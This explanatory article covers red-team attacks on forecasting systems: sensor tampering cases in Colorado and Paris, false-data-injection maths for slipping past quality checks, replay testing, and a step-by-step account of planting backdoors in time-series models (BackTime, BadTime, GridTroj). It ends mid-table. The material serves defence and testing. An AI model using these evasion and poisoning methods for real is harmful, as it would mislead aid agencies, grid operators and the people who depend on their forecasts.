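# Red-team attacks on forecasting systems and how each is tested

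## What is a forecasting system, and where can it be attacked?

A forecasting system turns data about the present into a prediction that someone acts on. For example, a river agency measures water levels and warns a town, and a welfare ministry estimates which households are poor and pays them. The system includes the instruments and surveys that collect the data, the predictive model that turns the data into a number, and the decision that people or software make based on that number. Attacking the system means deliberately making that decision wrong. A red team tries to do this with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.

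Aid agencies already release money based on forecasts. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) describes a scheme in Turkana, Kenya, in which the International Rescue Committee registered 1,300 households to receive cash if a drought or flood indicator in government forecasts reached a threshold. The indicator never did, so no cash went out. Six months of work by a team of eight had cost roughly $112,000. In July 2026, the World Food Programme launched aid ahead of floods in the Chittagong Hill Tracts of Bangladesh (BSS, *WFP activates pre-flood assistance in CHT vulnerable areas*, 2026).

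### One forecast, from gauge to payment

A hypothetical flood service in a river valley reads 100 gauges, which measure the height of the water, and releases cash when the forecast probability of a flood reaches 60%. The valley has 10,000 households, of which 2,500 are poor. A targeting algorithm, which decides who receives help, ranks every household by predicted poverty, and the service pays the top 2,000. Even with a flawless ranking and no attack, 500 poor households would receive nothing, so the exclusion error, the share of intended recipients who get no help, cannot fall below 20%.

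Suppose it has rained for two days. In the morning the gauges send in their readings. Quality control, a set of automatic checks, rejects implausible readings, such as a river depth of forty metres or a number that hasn't changed since Sunday. Data assimilation then combines the remaining readings with the previous forecast to estimate the current state of the river, including the stretches that have no gauge. The model uses that estimate to calculate a 64% probability of flooding. This is above the action threshold, the forecast value at which the service releases money, so the software takes the top 2,000 names from the ranking and prepares the payments. A duty officer, who can override the forecast, reviews it and lets it stand. The cash goes out before anyone knows whether the river will flood.

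The flood model and the poverty ranking were both trained long before that morning. The flood model used years of old gauge readings, each paired with a record of whether the valley flooded, and the poverty ranking used a household survey. An attacker can get at this training data too, so the system has more points of attack than the morning's events suggest.

| Stage | Attack | What the attacker does | When |
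|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning | Corrupts the records from which a model learns, so that the trained model misbehaves | Before or during training |
| Gauges and data feeds | Sensor tampering | Makes an instrument or its feed report false values | While the system runs |
| Input to the finished model | Adversarial input | Changes the input slightly and on purpose, so that the output is wrong | While the system runs |
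| News reports, if the service adds a language model that reads them | Planted news | Publishes a false article for the model to pick up | While the system runs |
| Ranking of households | Gaming of the targeting rule or of its fairness test | Exploits the rule so that a group loses out while the system looks sound | Either |
| Duty officer | Social engineering | Deceives or presses staff into a harmful action | While the system runs |

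Quality control and the action threshold have no row in the table. Quality control is an obstacle to the attacker, and a red team tests it by checking which false readings get through. The action threshold determines how far the attacker needs to shift the forecast. If the forecast would be 52% without an attack, a shift of eight points is enough to reach the threshold, and a larger one would only attract attention.

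The last column matters for repair. Someone who tampers with a live gauge has to keep at it, because the forecasts begin to recover once the false readings stop. Poisoned training data keeps affecting the model after the attack ends, until somebody finds the bad records and retrains it. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise the model works normally. In a forecasting system, tampering with live readings can also poison training data, because this year's readings usually go into the archive that trains next year's model.

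### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

Whether someone could attack the flood service depends on their goal, knowledge and access, which a threat model specifies. For example, a hypothetical shopkeeper in the valley who sells on credit wants a payout in a dry week so that his customers can settle their debts. He knows the published probabilities and the 60% rule but nothing about the model, and he has access only to the two gauges on the bridge behind his shop. A team can test whether false readings from those two gauges, out of 100, raise the forecast from, say, 45% to 60%. If the shopkeeper had a cousin who maintained the software, the team would need a different test, which would probably give a different answer.

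The common vocabulary for such statements comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains a classification of attacks on machine learning. The latest final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has a full part on predictive AI, which includes flood models. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

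Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by goal, distinguishing those on integrity, availability and privacy. The shopkeeper's plan is an integrity violation because he wants the system to keep working and to produce the output he has chosen. An attacker who poisoned the training data until the forecasts were useless to everybody would cause an availability breakdown. Working out a family's income from the behaviour of the poverty ranking would compromise privacy.

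The classification lists six forms of access. An attacker may control the training data (the valley's old gauge readings), the data given to the finished model (today's readings), the model's parameters, or its source code, including any free software library it depends on. An attacker with query access can submit inputs and see the outputs. The sixth form concerns labels, the correct answers attached to training records, which in this example record whether the valley flooded. An attacker who can alter old readings but not the flood records has a harder job, and researchers study that case separately as clean-label poisoning.

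To use a backdoor planted through poisoned data, an attacker must control both the training data, to plant the backdoor, and the live input, to show the model the trigger. This is difficult in most applications. In the flood service, control of a single gauge could provide both, though the attacker would have to wait for the next round of training.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and can calculate which change to which input would move the output most. A black-box attacker has none of this knowledge and has to experiment. If the model returns a score, such as a probability, the attacker can make small changes to the input and use the resulting changes in the score to work out which direction is best. If it returns only a verdict, such as alarm or no alarm,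 the attacker can still trace the boundary between the two by trying different inputs. A third method requires little contact with the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, plans a white-box attack on it, and uses the result against the real system. This can work because different models often learn overlapping boundaries for the same task. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

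Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques can fool a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. An online service that answers in milliseconds could process that many quickly. But if the invented flood service issues one forecast a day, 1,000 attempts would take nearly three years, and the attacker would have to supply false gauge readings every day. An outsider would do better to build a substitute model from public river records.

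White-box tests are useful as a worst case, although few attackers will ever have the model file. If a competent attack with full knowledge of the model fails, an attacker with the same access but less knowledge should fail too. If the attack succeeds, the result proves less, and the team then has to find out how much of that knowledge the attack needed.

The classification excludes unintended errors and leaves conventional break-ins on the surrounding computers to the older cybersecurity literature. Its index of attacks on predictive AI also has no entry for talking a duty officer into an override. A red team that worked only from this list would miss some of the easiest routes into the flood service.

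### Why forecasts make unusual targets

Researchers first demonstrated adversarial inputs in cybersecurity and image recognition. If a model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, anyone can see the error by looking at the sign. A flood forecast for Thursday can't be checked that way on Tuesday, when the only evidence against it is another forecast. By the time the outcome is known, people have already spent the money or decided not to evacuate.

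Even once the outcomes are known, they may not reveal an attack. Suppose that every alarm from the invented service came at exactly 60%, and that the probabilities were well calibrated. On average, four alarms in ten would still lead to no flood. The chance of six or more dry alarms in ten is about 17%, so a manager who counted six could reasonably call it bad luck, even if an attacker had caused two of them. A valley with two alarms a year would need five years to collect those ten. The closer the alarm threshold is to 50%, the harder it is to distinguish an attack from bad luck.

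The inputs are another difficulty because they often belong to other people. Some of the 100 gauges might belong to a dam operator and others to a neighbouring country, and the household survey might come from a contractor. Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer* that governments and firms increasingly depend on data and models they do not fully control, and that an attacker may not have to break into anything, since it can be enough to leave corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it. The memorandum is about national security and gives much of its attention to large language models, but the argument seems to apply readily to river forecasting, because the flood service can secure its own systems but has no say over the dam operator's.

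Attackers can also gain from either kind of error. A false alarm sends cash to 2,000 households and, through them, to their creditors. A missed flood keeps the money in the fund and helps anyone who wants the service to look incompetent. Defending against only one of these errors is therefore risky. A rule that staff must double-check every alarm won't catch a missed flood, and people rarely investigate a day without an alarm. In Turkana, a season with no payment was a normal result.

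### What a red team does that other checks do not

The term "red team" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces represented Prussia's forces and red pieces the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security, where independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems.

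An accuracy test runs the service's model on past seasons and counts how often the forecast was right. The weather data from those seasons were not chosen to push the forecast across the 60% threshold. If a model does well on a thousand ordinary days and fails on the one day that somebody has prepared for it, its average accuracy barely changes. An audit compares the service with a written standard, checking, for example, whether technicians calibrated the gauges on schedule and whether the log records every override. The service can meet the whole standard and still pay out on a forged reading if the standard's writers didn't anticipate that forgery. A red team instead starts with the attacker's goal, such as getting cash in a dry week, and uses whatever method achieves it.

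Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call this imitation of real adversaries the defining feature of red teaming, and they point out that adversaries attack the weakest link whether or not it involves AI. Red teams are more specialised. The paper draws on a review of 99 publications about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cyber red teams. All of the AI publications described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber publications did. The AI teams reported no scanning of the wider system and no exploitation of ordinary software flaws. On the flood service, an AI red team might test tiny changes to the model's input and miss that the gauge network still accepts the factory password, while a cyber red team would find the password but might never open the training data.

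Sinha and colleagues also want AI teams to adopt the formal rules of engagement that cyber teams use, which set out what the attackers may touch. These rules matter for a flood service because a careless test could pay the wrong people or hold back a real warning. Most of the dangerous attempts therefore belong on a replica, a copy of the system that doesn't affect real decisions.

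## Can someone change a forecast or a payout by tampering with a sensor?

Two Colorado farmers changed an insurance payout by tampering with sensors and went to prison for it. In Paris, somebody may have tampered with an airport thermometer to win bets on the weather in April 2026. Both payouts depended directly on a measurement, with no predictive model in between. A forecast is harder to change because data assimilation weighs each reading against other readings and the previous forecast. The difficulty varies by system, and a team can measure it on a replica.

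### The Colorado rain gauges

The policies in this case paid when official gauges recorded too little rain, even if the grass grew well. Most crop insurance pays only when a farmer proves a poor harvest. According to The Colorado Sun, the government divides the area into squares 17 miles on a side, each with at least four weather stations. A farmer picks two months that matter for the crop and a cut-off, such as 80% of the square's average rainfall. The policy pays if the recorded rainfall is at or below the cut-off. A premium of about $200 buys $2,000 of cover, and the government pays roughly half of it.

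One gauge can decide whether policies pay under such a rule. As a simplified example, suppose the index is the average of four gauges, a square usually gets 4 inches of rain in April and May, and 3.8 inches fall at each gauge this year. The cut-off is 3.2 inches, so no policy should pay. If one gauge records zero, the average drops to 2.85 inches and every policy in the square with that cut-off pays.

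Between July 2016 and June 2017, Patrick Esch, Ed Dean Jagers and others covered or blocked rain gauges in south-eastern Colorado, cut their wires or disabled the buckets inside, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado). Each gauge has a small seesaw bucket that tips and sends a signal for every hundredth of an inch of rain. A blocked gauge sends no signal, just like a working gauge in a drought. One farmhand went to his share of the gauges just before rainstorms. By the end of June 2017, the group had collected about $3 million.

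Weather staff had noticed storms with no recorded rain, and technicians had filed more than a dozen repair tickets. Jennifer Stark, who then ran the regional weather office, told The Colorado Sun that human interference "did not occur to me or any of our staff". Fraud investigators from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had seen warning signs in the insurance claims, and they made the connection when they visited her office.

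Both farmers pleaded guilty. Esch received two months in prison and Jagers six. Together they had to pay $3.1 million in restitution, and they agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims. The farmhand, who had extorted money from Esch for years, became a whistleblower. He died before the settlement, so his share of about $500,000 went to his estate. He had told the government the tampering went back to at least 2010. Prosecutors looked into the earlier years but were constrained by statutes of limitations.

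The July 2019 audit *Annual Forage Program and Followup on Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage Program Recommendations*, by the USDA's Office of Inspector General, found a wider problem. It covered three states and described 12 gauges in two of them with badly wrong readings for 2016 and 2017. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which collects the rainfall data, found evidence of tampering on 11. One gauge recorded no rain for eight months while nearby gauges recorded some, and the auditors left open whether that was an accident.

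In one state, apparently Colorado, the false readings led to at least $8.52 million in overpayments. Three producers accounted for about $3.54 million of that. The total is much larger than the restitution, probably in part because a false drought triggers payments to everyone with a policy in the affected square, including farmers who know nothing about the fraud.

NOAA officials dated the first tampering to the middle or end of 2015. The Risk Management Agency, the part of the department that runs crop insurance, learned of it in December 2016 from a private company. The agency had no check of its own for odd readings, and outsiders had reported every case of tampering that the auditors reviewed. A clerk with a spreadsheet could have spotted a gauge that read zero for eight months while nearby gauges recorded rain.

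### The Paris thermometer

Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people bet on real events. In April 2026 it settled bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris using a single sensor belonging to the national weather service, Météo-France, at Charles de Gaulle airport. Mealha (2026) reported in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* that the reading rose by 4 °C in twelve minutes on the evening of 6 April and passed 22 °C. Most bettors had expected a high of 18 °C.

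The second spike, on 15 April, was stranger. The temperature had reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and begun to fall. It then jumped from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes while the humidity dropped sharply, according to station data in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each spike set the official high for its day. Bets on the two days' contracts totaled roughly $1.4 million, with each day drawing more than double the usual volume.

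Accounts of the winnings on 6 April differ. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* reported $14,000 for one user, while Mealha reported almost €30,000. The figures for 15 April are more certain. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that one trader staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398, which implies that the market gave the bet about a 1 in 180 chance of winning. The stake was 20 times the trader's usual bet, and the trader later deleted the account.

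Météo-France inspected the station, analysed its data and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. The complaint did not rely only on unusual readings. It was also based on "physical observations of one of our instruments", as quoted by The Connexion. The firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the 15 April spike, which is good evidence that something local disturbed the sensor.

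There are still only suspicions about who tampered with the sensor and how. Météo-France did not officially link the tampering to Polymarket. The hair dryer story comes from online forums, where others suggested a lighter. The timing of the bets is strong circumstantial evidence, but it can't establish who, if anyone, stood beside the sensor.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. On 17 July, the French gambling regulator (ANJ) still wrote only that weather sensors "may have been hacked" and reported no arrest in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). The regulator had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket on 16 July, mainly for promoting illegal gambling. It also complained that the platform did not verify users' identities, which makes it hard to trace a winning bet to a person.

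In two cases, people who spotted false sensor readings after settlement could not change who got paid. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, on 19 April but let the earlier bets stand. In the United States, auditors wanted $8.52 million in insurance payouts returned, but the Risk Management Agency refused because its rules treat a published rainfall index as conclusively accurate.

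Pilots and controllers also use data from the Paris sensor for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway, Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who was among those who reported the anomaly, told Insurance Journal. A bettor trying to win a few thousand dollars could have put aircraft at risk without considering the danger. A red team that experimented on a live instrument could create the same risk.

### What the automatic checks would catch

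Quality control usually begins with a range check, which rejects values outside fixed limits. This check would not have caught the 22 °C reading in Paris, because the limits must be wide enough to allow ordinary summer temperatures there. It is even weaker against the Colorado method, because zero rain is an ordinary reading in dry country.

A jump check limits how far a reading may move in a given time. A limit of 3 °C in twelve minutes would have rejected both Paris spikes. But a thunderstorm can cool the air that quickly, so a tight limit also rejects real readings, often when people most need them. An attacker can also evade the check by raising the reading slowly, since a false rise of 5 °C spread over an hour is only 1 °C every twelve minutes.

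Neighbour checks compare a station's reading with those of nearby stations. Suppose the neighbours average 18.0 °C, with a standard deviation (the typical scatter around that average) of 0.8 °C. A reading of 22.0 °C is 4.0 °C above the average, or five standard deviations. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a sensor that nobody has tampered with would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than once in a million readings.

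The limit has to be much lower than that to catch smaller changes, but a lower limit also flags more genuine readings. With a limit of three deviations, or 2.4 °C, about one genuine reading in 370 fails. A network of 100 thermometers reporting every hour produces 2,400 readings a day, so staff would have to check six or seven false flags daily. At five deviations they would get about one every two years, but an attacker could then falsify a reading by almost 4 °C without being flagged. Real scatter tends to have more extreme values than the bell curve, so the true counts would probably be higher.

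A slow drift can go undetected by the three-deviation limit for weeks. If an attacker starts at the neighbours' average and raises one station's reading by 0.1 °C a day, the error doesn't exceed the 2.4 °C limit until day 25. A check on the weekly average catches the same drift on day 13, because averaging seven daily differences reduces the random scatter from 0.8 °C to about 0.3 °C and so lowers the limit to about 0.9 °C. This assumes that each day's error is independent of the last. A station in a sheltered spot may run warm for weeks, in which case averaging helps less.

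### Why false readings that agree can pass

Every check that compares a sensor with its neighbours depends on the neighbours' readings being genuine. In a 2009 paper on electric power grids, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter worked out what happens when those readings are falsified, an attack they called false data injection. Grid operators can't measure everything they need to know, so they estimate the state of the network from many meters and look for meters that disagree with the estimate.

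The readings follow the equation z = Hx + e, where z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities, such as the true water levels along a river, and e is random error. The matrix H converts any values of x into the readings that perfect instruments would give. The operator picks the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, usually by least squares. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. A large residual is a sign of a bad meter.

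An attacker can choose a false shift c and add a = Hc to the readings. The readings become H(x + c) + e, which is what untampered instruments would have given if the true state had been x + c. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c). The two Hc terms cancel, leaving the original residual, z − Hx̂. If the readings passed the check before the attack, they still pass it afterwards, however strict the limit.

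Three meters that all measure the depth of one pool, in metres, are enough to show this. The estimate is their average.

| Readings | Meter A | Meter B | Meter C | Estimate | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| A raised by 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| All raised by 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Adding an error to one meter shifts the estimate by a third of that error and leaves an obvious residual. If an attacker adds the same error to all three meters, the estimate shifts by the full amount and the residuals show no trace of the change.

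The attacker needs to know H, at least roughly, and to control enough meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that with m readings and n unknowns, control of any m − n + 1 readings is enough for an undetectable attack. In the pool example, that means all three meters. If the invented flood service used its 100 gauges to estimate 40 unknown levels, any 61 gauges would be enough, but a well-chosen few can also work. For example, if a tributary has one gauge and no other reading depends on its level, an attacker can falsify that gauge alone without changing the residual.

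The Colorado farmers did not need algebra to get past a neighbour check, which compares each gauge with those nearby. When several gauges in a district all record no rain, they agree with one another and the check finds no discrepancy. Weather staff became suspicious because of the clouds, which gave them a second, untampered kind of evidence about the same rain.

A forecasting system can also check new readings against its previous forecast. Suppose that forecast puts the pool at 2.0 metres and the service gives it the same weight as the readings. If an attacker shifts the readings together by 0.9 metres, the estimate moves by only 0.45, and the gap between forecast and readings is large enough to notice. But the next forecast starts from the corrupted estimate. If the model only carries the level forward and the attacker keeps going, the error grows to about 0.68 metres in the second round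 and 0.79 in the third, while the gap shrinks each time. A real river model also uses rainfall, which would pull the estimate back somewhat. The first rounds are still the best chance of catching the attack, so a patient attacker would start with a smaller shift.

### Testing with recorded data

A team can try all of this without touching an instrument. It replays a past season of gauge readings through the replica in their original order and with their original delays, using the same quality control, assimilation and model. The first run uses unchanged data to produce the baseline forecasts and show how many genuine readings the checks reject. The team then repeats the run many times with false readings, varying the gauge, the date and the size of the change. The settings for the invented flood service might look like this.

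| False readings | Example | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | One gauge reads 1 metre too high for 15 minutes | Can a single bad reading reach the forecast? |
| Drift | One gauge rises by an extra centimetre a day for two months | How large is the error before a check responds? |
| Frozen value | One gauge repeats its last reading all through a storm | Can the checks tell a dead gauge from a steady river? |
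| Coordinated change | Every gauge on one tributary reads 30 centimetres too high | Does any evidence from outside the tributary contradict them? |

The detection rate is the share of these attacks that the checks flag. The team should report it with the number of false alarms from the unchanged run, because a check that rejected every reading would detect every attack. Both should be reported at several settings of each limit, so that the owner can choose how many false alarms a week the staff can handle.

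Delay is best measured as the time until somebody stops the payment or removes the gauge, because a warning may not lead to action. In Paris, members of Infoclimat, a weather enthusiasts' association, flagged the first spike, but Polymarket was still using the same sensor when the second came nine days later. In Colorado, insurance payments continued while the repair tickets accumulated. A replay can measure how long the software takes to raise a flag, but the team has to find out separately who receives it and what that person does next.

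The last measurement is how many sensors an attacker must tamper with to push the forecast past the action threshold. The team takes the gauges the attacker could reach, holds each one at the most extreme value that quality control accepts, and records the forecast. Suppose the replay finds that the shopkeeper's two gauges can together add eight percentage points to the flood probability. That would cross the threshold on a day when the forecast without tampering is 52%, but not on a day when it is 45%, so the team should report the share of days on which the attack works.

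If an attacker could reach any gauge in the valley, the team has to search for the smallest group of gauges that would work. Testing every pair among 100 gauges takes 4,950 runs for each day of data, and testing every group of three takes 161,700. A quicker method adds one gauge at a time, always choosing the one that moves the forecast most. This method may miss a smaller group, so if the forecast crosses 60% with three gauges, the owner knows that three are enough but can't yet rule out two.

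The season recorded for a replay may already contain faults or old tampering, as the Colorado rainfall records did, so the team could mistake false readings for accurate ones. Such records can also end up in the training data, which is a separate attack. A replay also can't show whether a stranger could walk up to a gauge. To check that, the team visits the sites with the owner's permission, and it tries any physical interference on a spare instrument that isn't connected to the service.

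### Defences and what they cost

The strongest defence against coordinated false readings is an independent instrument, meaning one that an attacker can't reach in the same visit or through the same network. A second gauge on the same pole with the same data link adds little protection. Weather radar can check rain gauges because it measures from far away and works on a different principle, though it measures less exactly how much rain reaches the ground. Putting a second gauge at every site would give the flood service 200 instruments to maintain. The replay shows which gauges move the forecast most, so the service could start with those.

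Fences, cameras and switches that report an opened cabinet make tampering slower and riskier. They also need power and regular visits, which are hard to provide for stations spread over thousands of square miles, as they were in Colorado and Kansas. Owners can't lock the instruments away either, because thermometers need moving air and rain gauges need open sky. Site security makes most sense at the few places where a lot of money depends on one instrument, as it did in Paris.

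Basing a payout on several stations makes tampering with one sensor less useful to an attacker. If Polymarket had used three Paris stations on 15 April, and the other two had recorded highs of 18.6 °C and 18.9 °C, the average with the airport's 21.9 °C would have been 19.8 °C. The spike would still have raised the result by about a degree. The median (the middle value) would have been 18.9 °C. An attacker would have to falsify two of the three readings to push the median outside the range of the honest ones.

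Using the median of several gauges may hide a real rise in one river. If heavy rain falls on one tributary and only its gauge shows the river rising, the median across three valleys stays low and the people beside that tributary get no warning. Insurers face the same problem, because an index over a wider area is harder to falsify but matches each farm's losses less closely.

Changing the data supplier does not in itself add a sensor. Polymarket's move to Le Bourget replaced one airport sensor with another. Gil (2026) reported in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* that Polymarket's rival Kalshi began settling its market on New York's daily high in August 2026 with data from The Weather Company instead of the National Weather Service. Trading in Kalshi's climate and weather markets was on pace for $1.1 billion a year. People have more control over a thermometer than over the weather, and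 the French regulator listed weather bets among those that looked rigged. Gil, however, described such markets as far less vulnerable to insider trading than others, because people have so little control over the weather.

Holding a payment until somebody has checked the readings would have helped in both cases, and the only drawback is the delay. A crop insurer can wait a few weeks, but the flood service is meant to pay out before the flood arrives, so its checks have to run within hours and its staff have to settle doubtful cases the same day.

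After the audit, the Risk Management Agency and NOAA adopted a simpler rule. They put a suspicious gauge on a list and drop it from the data until somebody has investigated and cleared it. This stops a blocked gauge from triggering payments, but an attacker who wanted the flood service to miss a flood could make the best upstream gauge look faulty so that quality control removes it. A team should therefore also replay the season with each important gauge missing, and see how often the forecast for a real flood then stays below 60%.

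## Can poisoned training data plant a hidden fault in a forecasting model?

In laboratory tests since 2024, researchers have used poisoned training data to plant backdoors in models that forecast traffic, weather and electricity data. The models stayed about as accurate as before on ordinary inputs. None of these tests used river gauges. The attacks need a lot of access, which an outsider rarely has but a data supplier or contractor might.

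Poisoning can also make a model less accurate overall. Suppose an attacker swaps the flood and no-flood records for a third of the days in the invented flood service's archive. The trained model would do badly when tested on last season's data, and the owner would probably look for the cause before using it. A backdoor or poison aimed at one social group can pass the same test because it barely changes overall accuracy.

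### How BackTime plants a backdoor

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, introduced the first backdoor attack on models that forecast many related series at once, such as the traffic at several hundred road sensors. The attacker can edit the training data but takes no part in the training. The victim's model reads the last 12 time steps and forecasts the next 12. The attack goes as follows:

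1. The attacker picks the series whose forecasts should go wrong, 30% of them in the main experiments.
2. The attacker trains an ordinary model on the clean data and picks the 3% of moments at which its forecasts are worst. A trial on one traffic dataset showed that a backdoor takes hold most easily there.
3. In the four time steps before each chosen moment, the attacker replaces the readings with the trigger, which is the last untouched reading plus small ups and downs.
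4. In the seven steps after that moment, the attacker writes a false pattern, which is the same untouched reading plus a fixed shape, such as a rise and fall.
5. The victim trains a model on the altered data and learns to expect the pattern after the trigger.

In an invented example, the last unaltered reading in a river archive is 2.00 metres. The next four readings are changed to 2.02, 1.97, 2.02 and 1.99 to form the trigger, and the readings after them are replaced with a false pattern that rises to 2.40 and falls back. A model trained on this sequence often enough will forecast a 40-centimetre rise whenever the readings fluctuate in the same way as the trigger.

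A small neural network generates each trigger from the readings just before it, within a size limit. The attacker has to train this generator without the victim's model, so they use a stand-in model. They train the stand-in on the poisoned data, adjust the generator to bring the stand-in's forecasts closer to the false pattern, and repeat. A penalty pushes the trigger's four changes to sum to about zero, which makes the trigger look like ordinary noise. To use the backdoor later, the attacker writes a trigger into the live readings, which is sensor tampering.

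Lin and colleagues tried the attack on five public datasets and three model designs. The errors below are averages over the three designs, in each dataset's own units. In the last two columns, a low number means the forecast was close to the attacker's pattern.

| Dataset | Ordinary error, clean model | Ordinary error, poisoned model | Distance from false pattern, clean model without trigger | Distance from false pattern, poisoned model with trigger |
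|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 (electricity) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

The poisoned models' ordinary error was 5.6% higher on PEMS03 but lower on three of the five datasets. An owner who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to reject these models.

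A much cruder attack, which replaced the generator with one fixed random trigger, also worked fairly well. It cut the distance on PEMS03 to 21.99, about three quarters of the reduction BackTime achieved. But it had no effect on one of the three designs, so an attacker could not rely on it.

The 3% figure understates how much of the archive changes, because the attacker alters 11 time steps for each chosen moment. If none of these steps overlap, the attacker rewrites a third of every attacked series, or about 10% of all readings. The attack still worked on PEMS03 at half that rate.

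Even so, two automatic anomaly detectors barely detected the alterations. Their AUC, the probability that a detector ranks an altered moment as more suspicious than a genuine one, was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The detectors did better in a later paper, *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which ran them on data poisoned by BackTime's procedure and reported average AUCs between 0.60 and 0.80 on three electricity datasets, including ETTm1. Screening that fails on one dataset may partly work on another, so an owner can only find out by testing it on their own data.

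### What later attacks added

BackTime was built for short forecasts of 12 time steps. BadTime, by Xiang and colleagues, extends the attack to 720 steps, which is 30 days of hourly readings. The effect of a small trigger tends to fade over that many steps, so BadTime splits the trigger between series that strongly influence the target and places each part at the delay where its series best predicts the target. For a river forecast, this might mean altering an upstream gauge's readings from several hours before the water reaches the target gauge. In the main tests, the attacker altered 14 of the 96 input time steps in each of two series to control the forecast of one series.

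The attacker in BadTime also runs the training, as a contractor might, and can therefore give the poisoned examples extra weight so that the clean ones don't outweigh them. By default the attacker poisons 10% of the examples. Before poisoning, about a third of these had outcomes similar to the false pattern, and the rest had outcomes as different from it as possible. If all the outcomes were similar to the pattern, the model could learn to associate it with other features of those examples rather than with the trigger.

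Across 42 combinations of dataset and model, the average distance between the forecast and the false pattern was 0.288 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.673 for BackTime. Ordinary error rose by only 0.7%. The attack weakens as the forecast gets longer. On one electricity dataset, the distance grew from 0.336 at 96 steps to 0.505 at 720 steps, where a clean model's distance was 0.960. The false pattern fills just over half of the forecast, or 396 steps of a 720-step forecast.

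BackTime's false pattern begins right after the trigger, at the same moment in every attacked series. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) lets the attacker choose a delay for each series. Its generator takes these delays as an extra input and shapes the trigger to match. A false flood wave could then appear at the upper gauges before the lower ones, as a real one would, which might make it more convincing to a duty officer. The attacker needs the training data but doesn't need to know the victim's model.

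On weather data, this attack reduced the distance to 3.48, compared with 23.22 for BackTime, but simply copying real readings that had come before similar patterns reduced it to 7.39. On PEMS03, the improvement over BackTime was smaller, 17.21 against 22.04. The delays were also short, because a seven-step pattern in a 12-step forecast can start at most five steps late. That is 25 minutes in the traffic data, but the traffic attack that Liu and colleagues use as their motivating example needs delays of up to two and a half hours.

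*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) presents GridTroj, an attack designed to cause costly decisions. A large forecast error may not do this, because it can fall at an hour when nobody acts on the forecast. Electricity distributors use forecasts of solar output and similar quantities to control voltage, schedule batteries and buy power. GridTroj first identifies which part of the forecast costs the operator most when it is wrong. It then searches past data for real stretches that would do the most damage if used as a forecast, adjusts them within physical limits, and uses the result as the false pattern.

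Chen and colleagues tested three operating tasks on four simulated networks. In the most complex task, which included charging electric cars, the operator's result under the attack was 27.8% worse than the best possible one, compared with 19.9% under BadTime, 17.2% under BackTime and 3.1% with a clean model. Voltage violations rose from 0.14% to 0.48%. In one case, the forecast predicted too much solar power, so the batteries didn't charge enough beforehand and the operator had to buy power at peak prices.

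Chen and colleagues describe their attacker as having no access to the model's design or training. But their procedure trains the forecasting model together with the trigger generator, so the results are more relevant to an attacker who controls the training. The idea of targeting the decision applies easily to the invented flood service, where an attacker only needs to raise one forecast above the action threshold, without making the model reproduce a whole false flood.

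### Which attacks fit a gauge network

Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) object in *TIMEGUARD* that BadTime gives the attacker full control over the training and every input variable, although in practice the inputs usually come from several sources. The current version of BadTime assumes less control over the inputs, since the attacker puts the trigger into a few series and can't change the others when using the backdoor. It still assumes full control over the training, but that is realistic for a service that pays a contractor to build its model.

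The access that each attack needs would look like this in the invented flood service.

| Attack | Access before or during training | Access when using the backdoor | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | Archived readings of 30% of the series | Live readings of the same series | A dam operator that supplies 30 of the 100 gauges |
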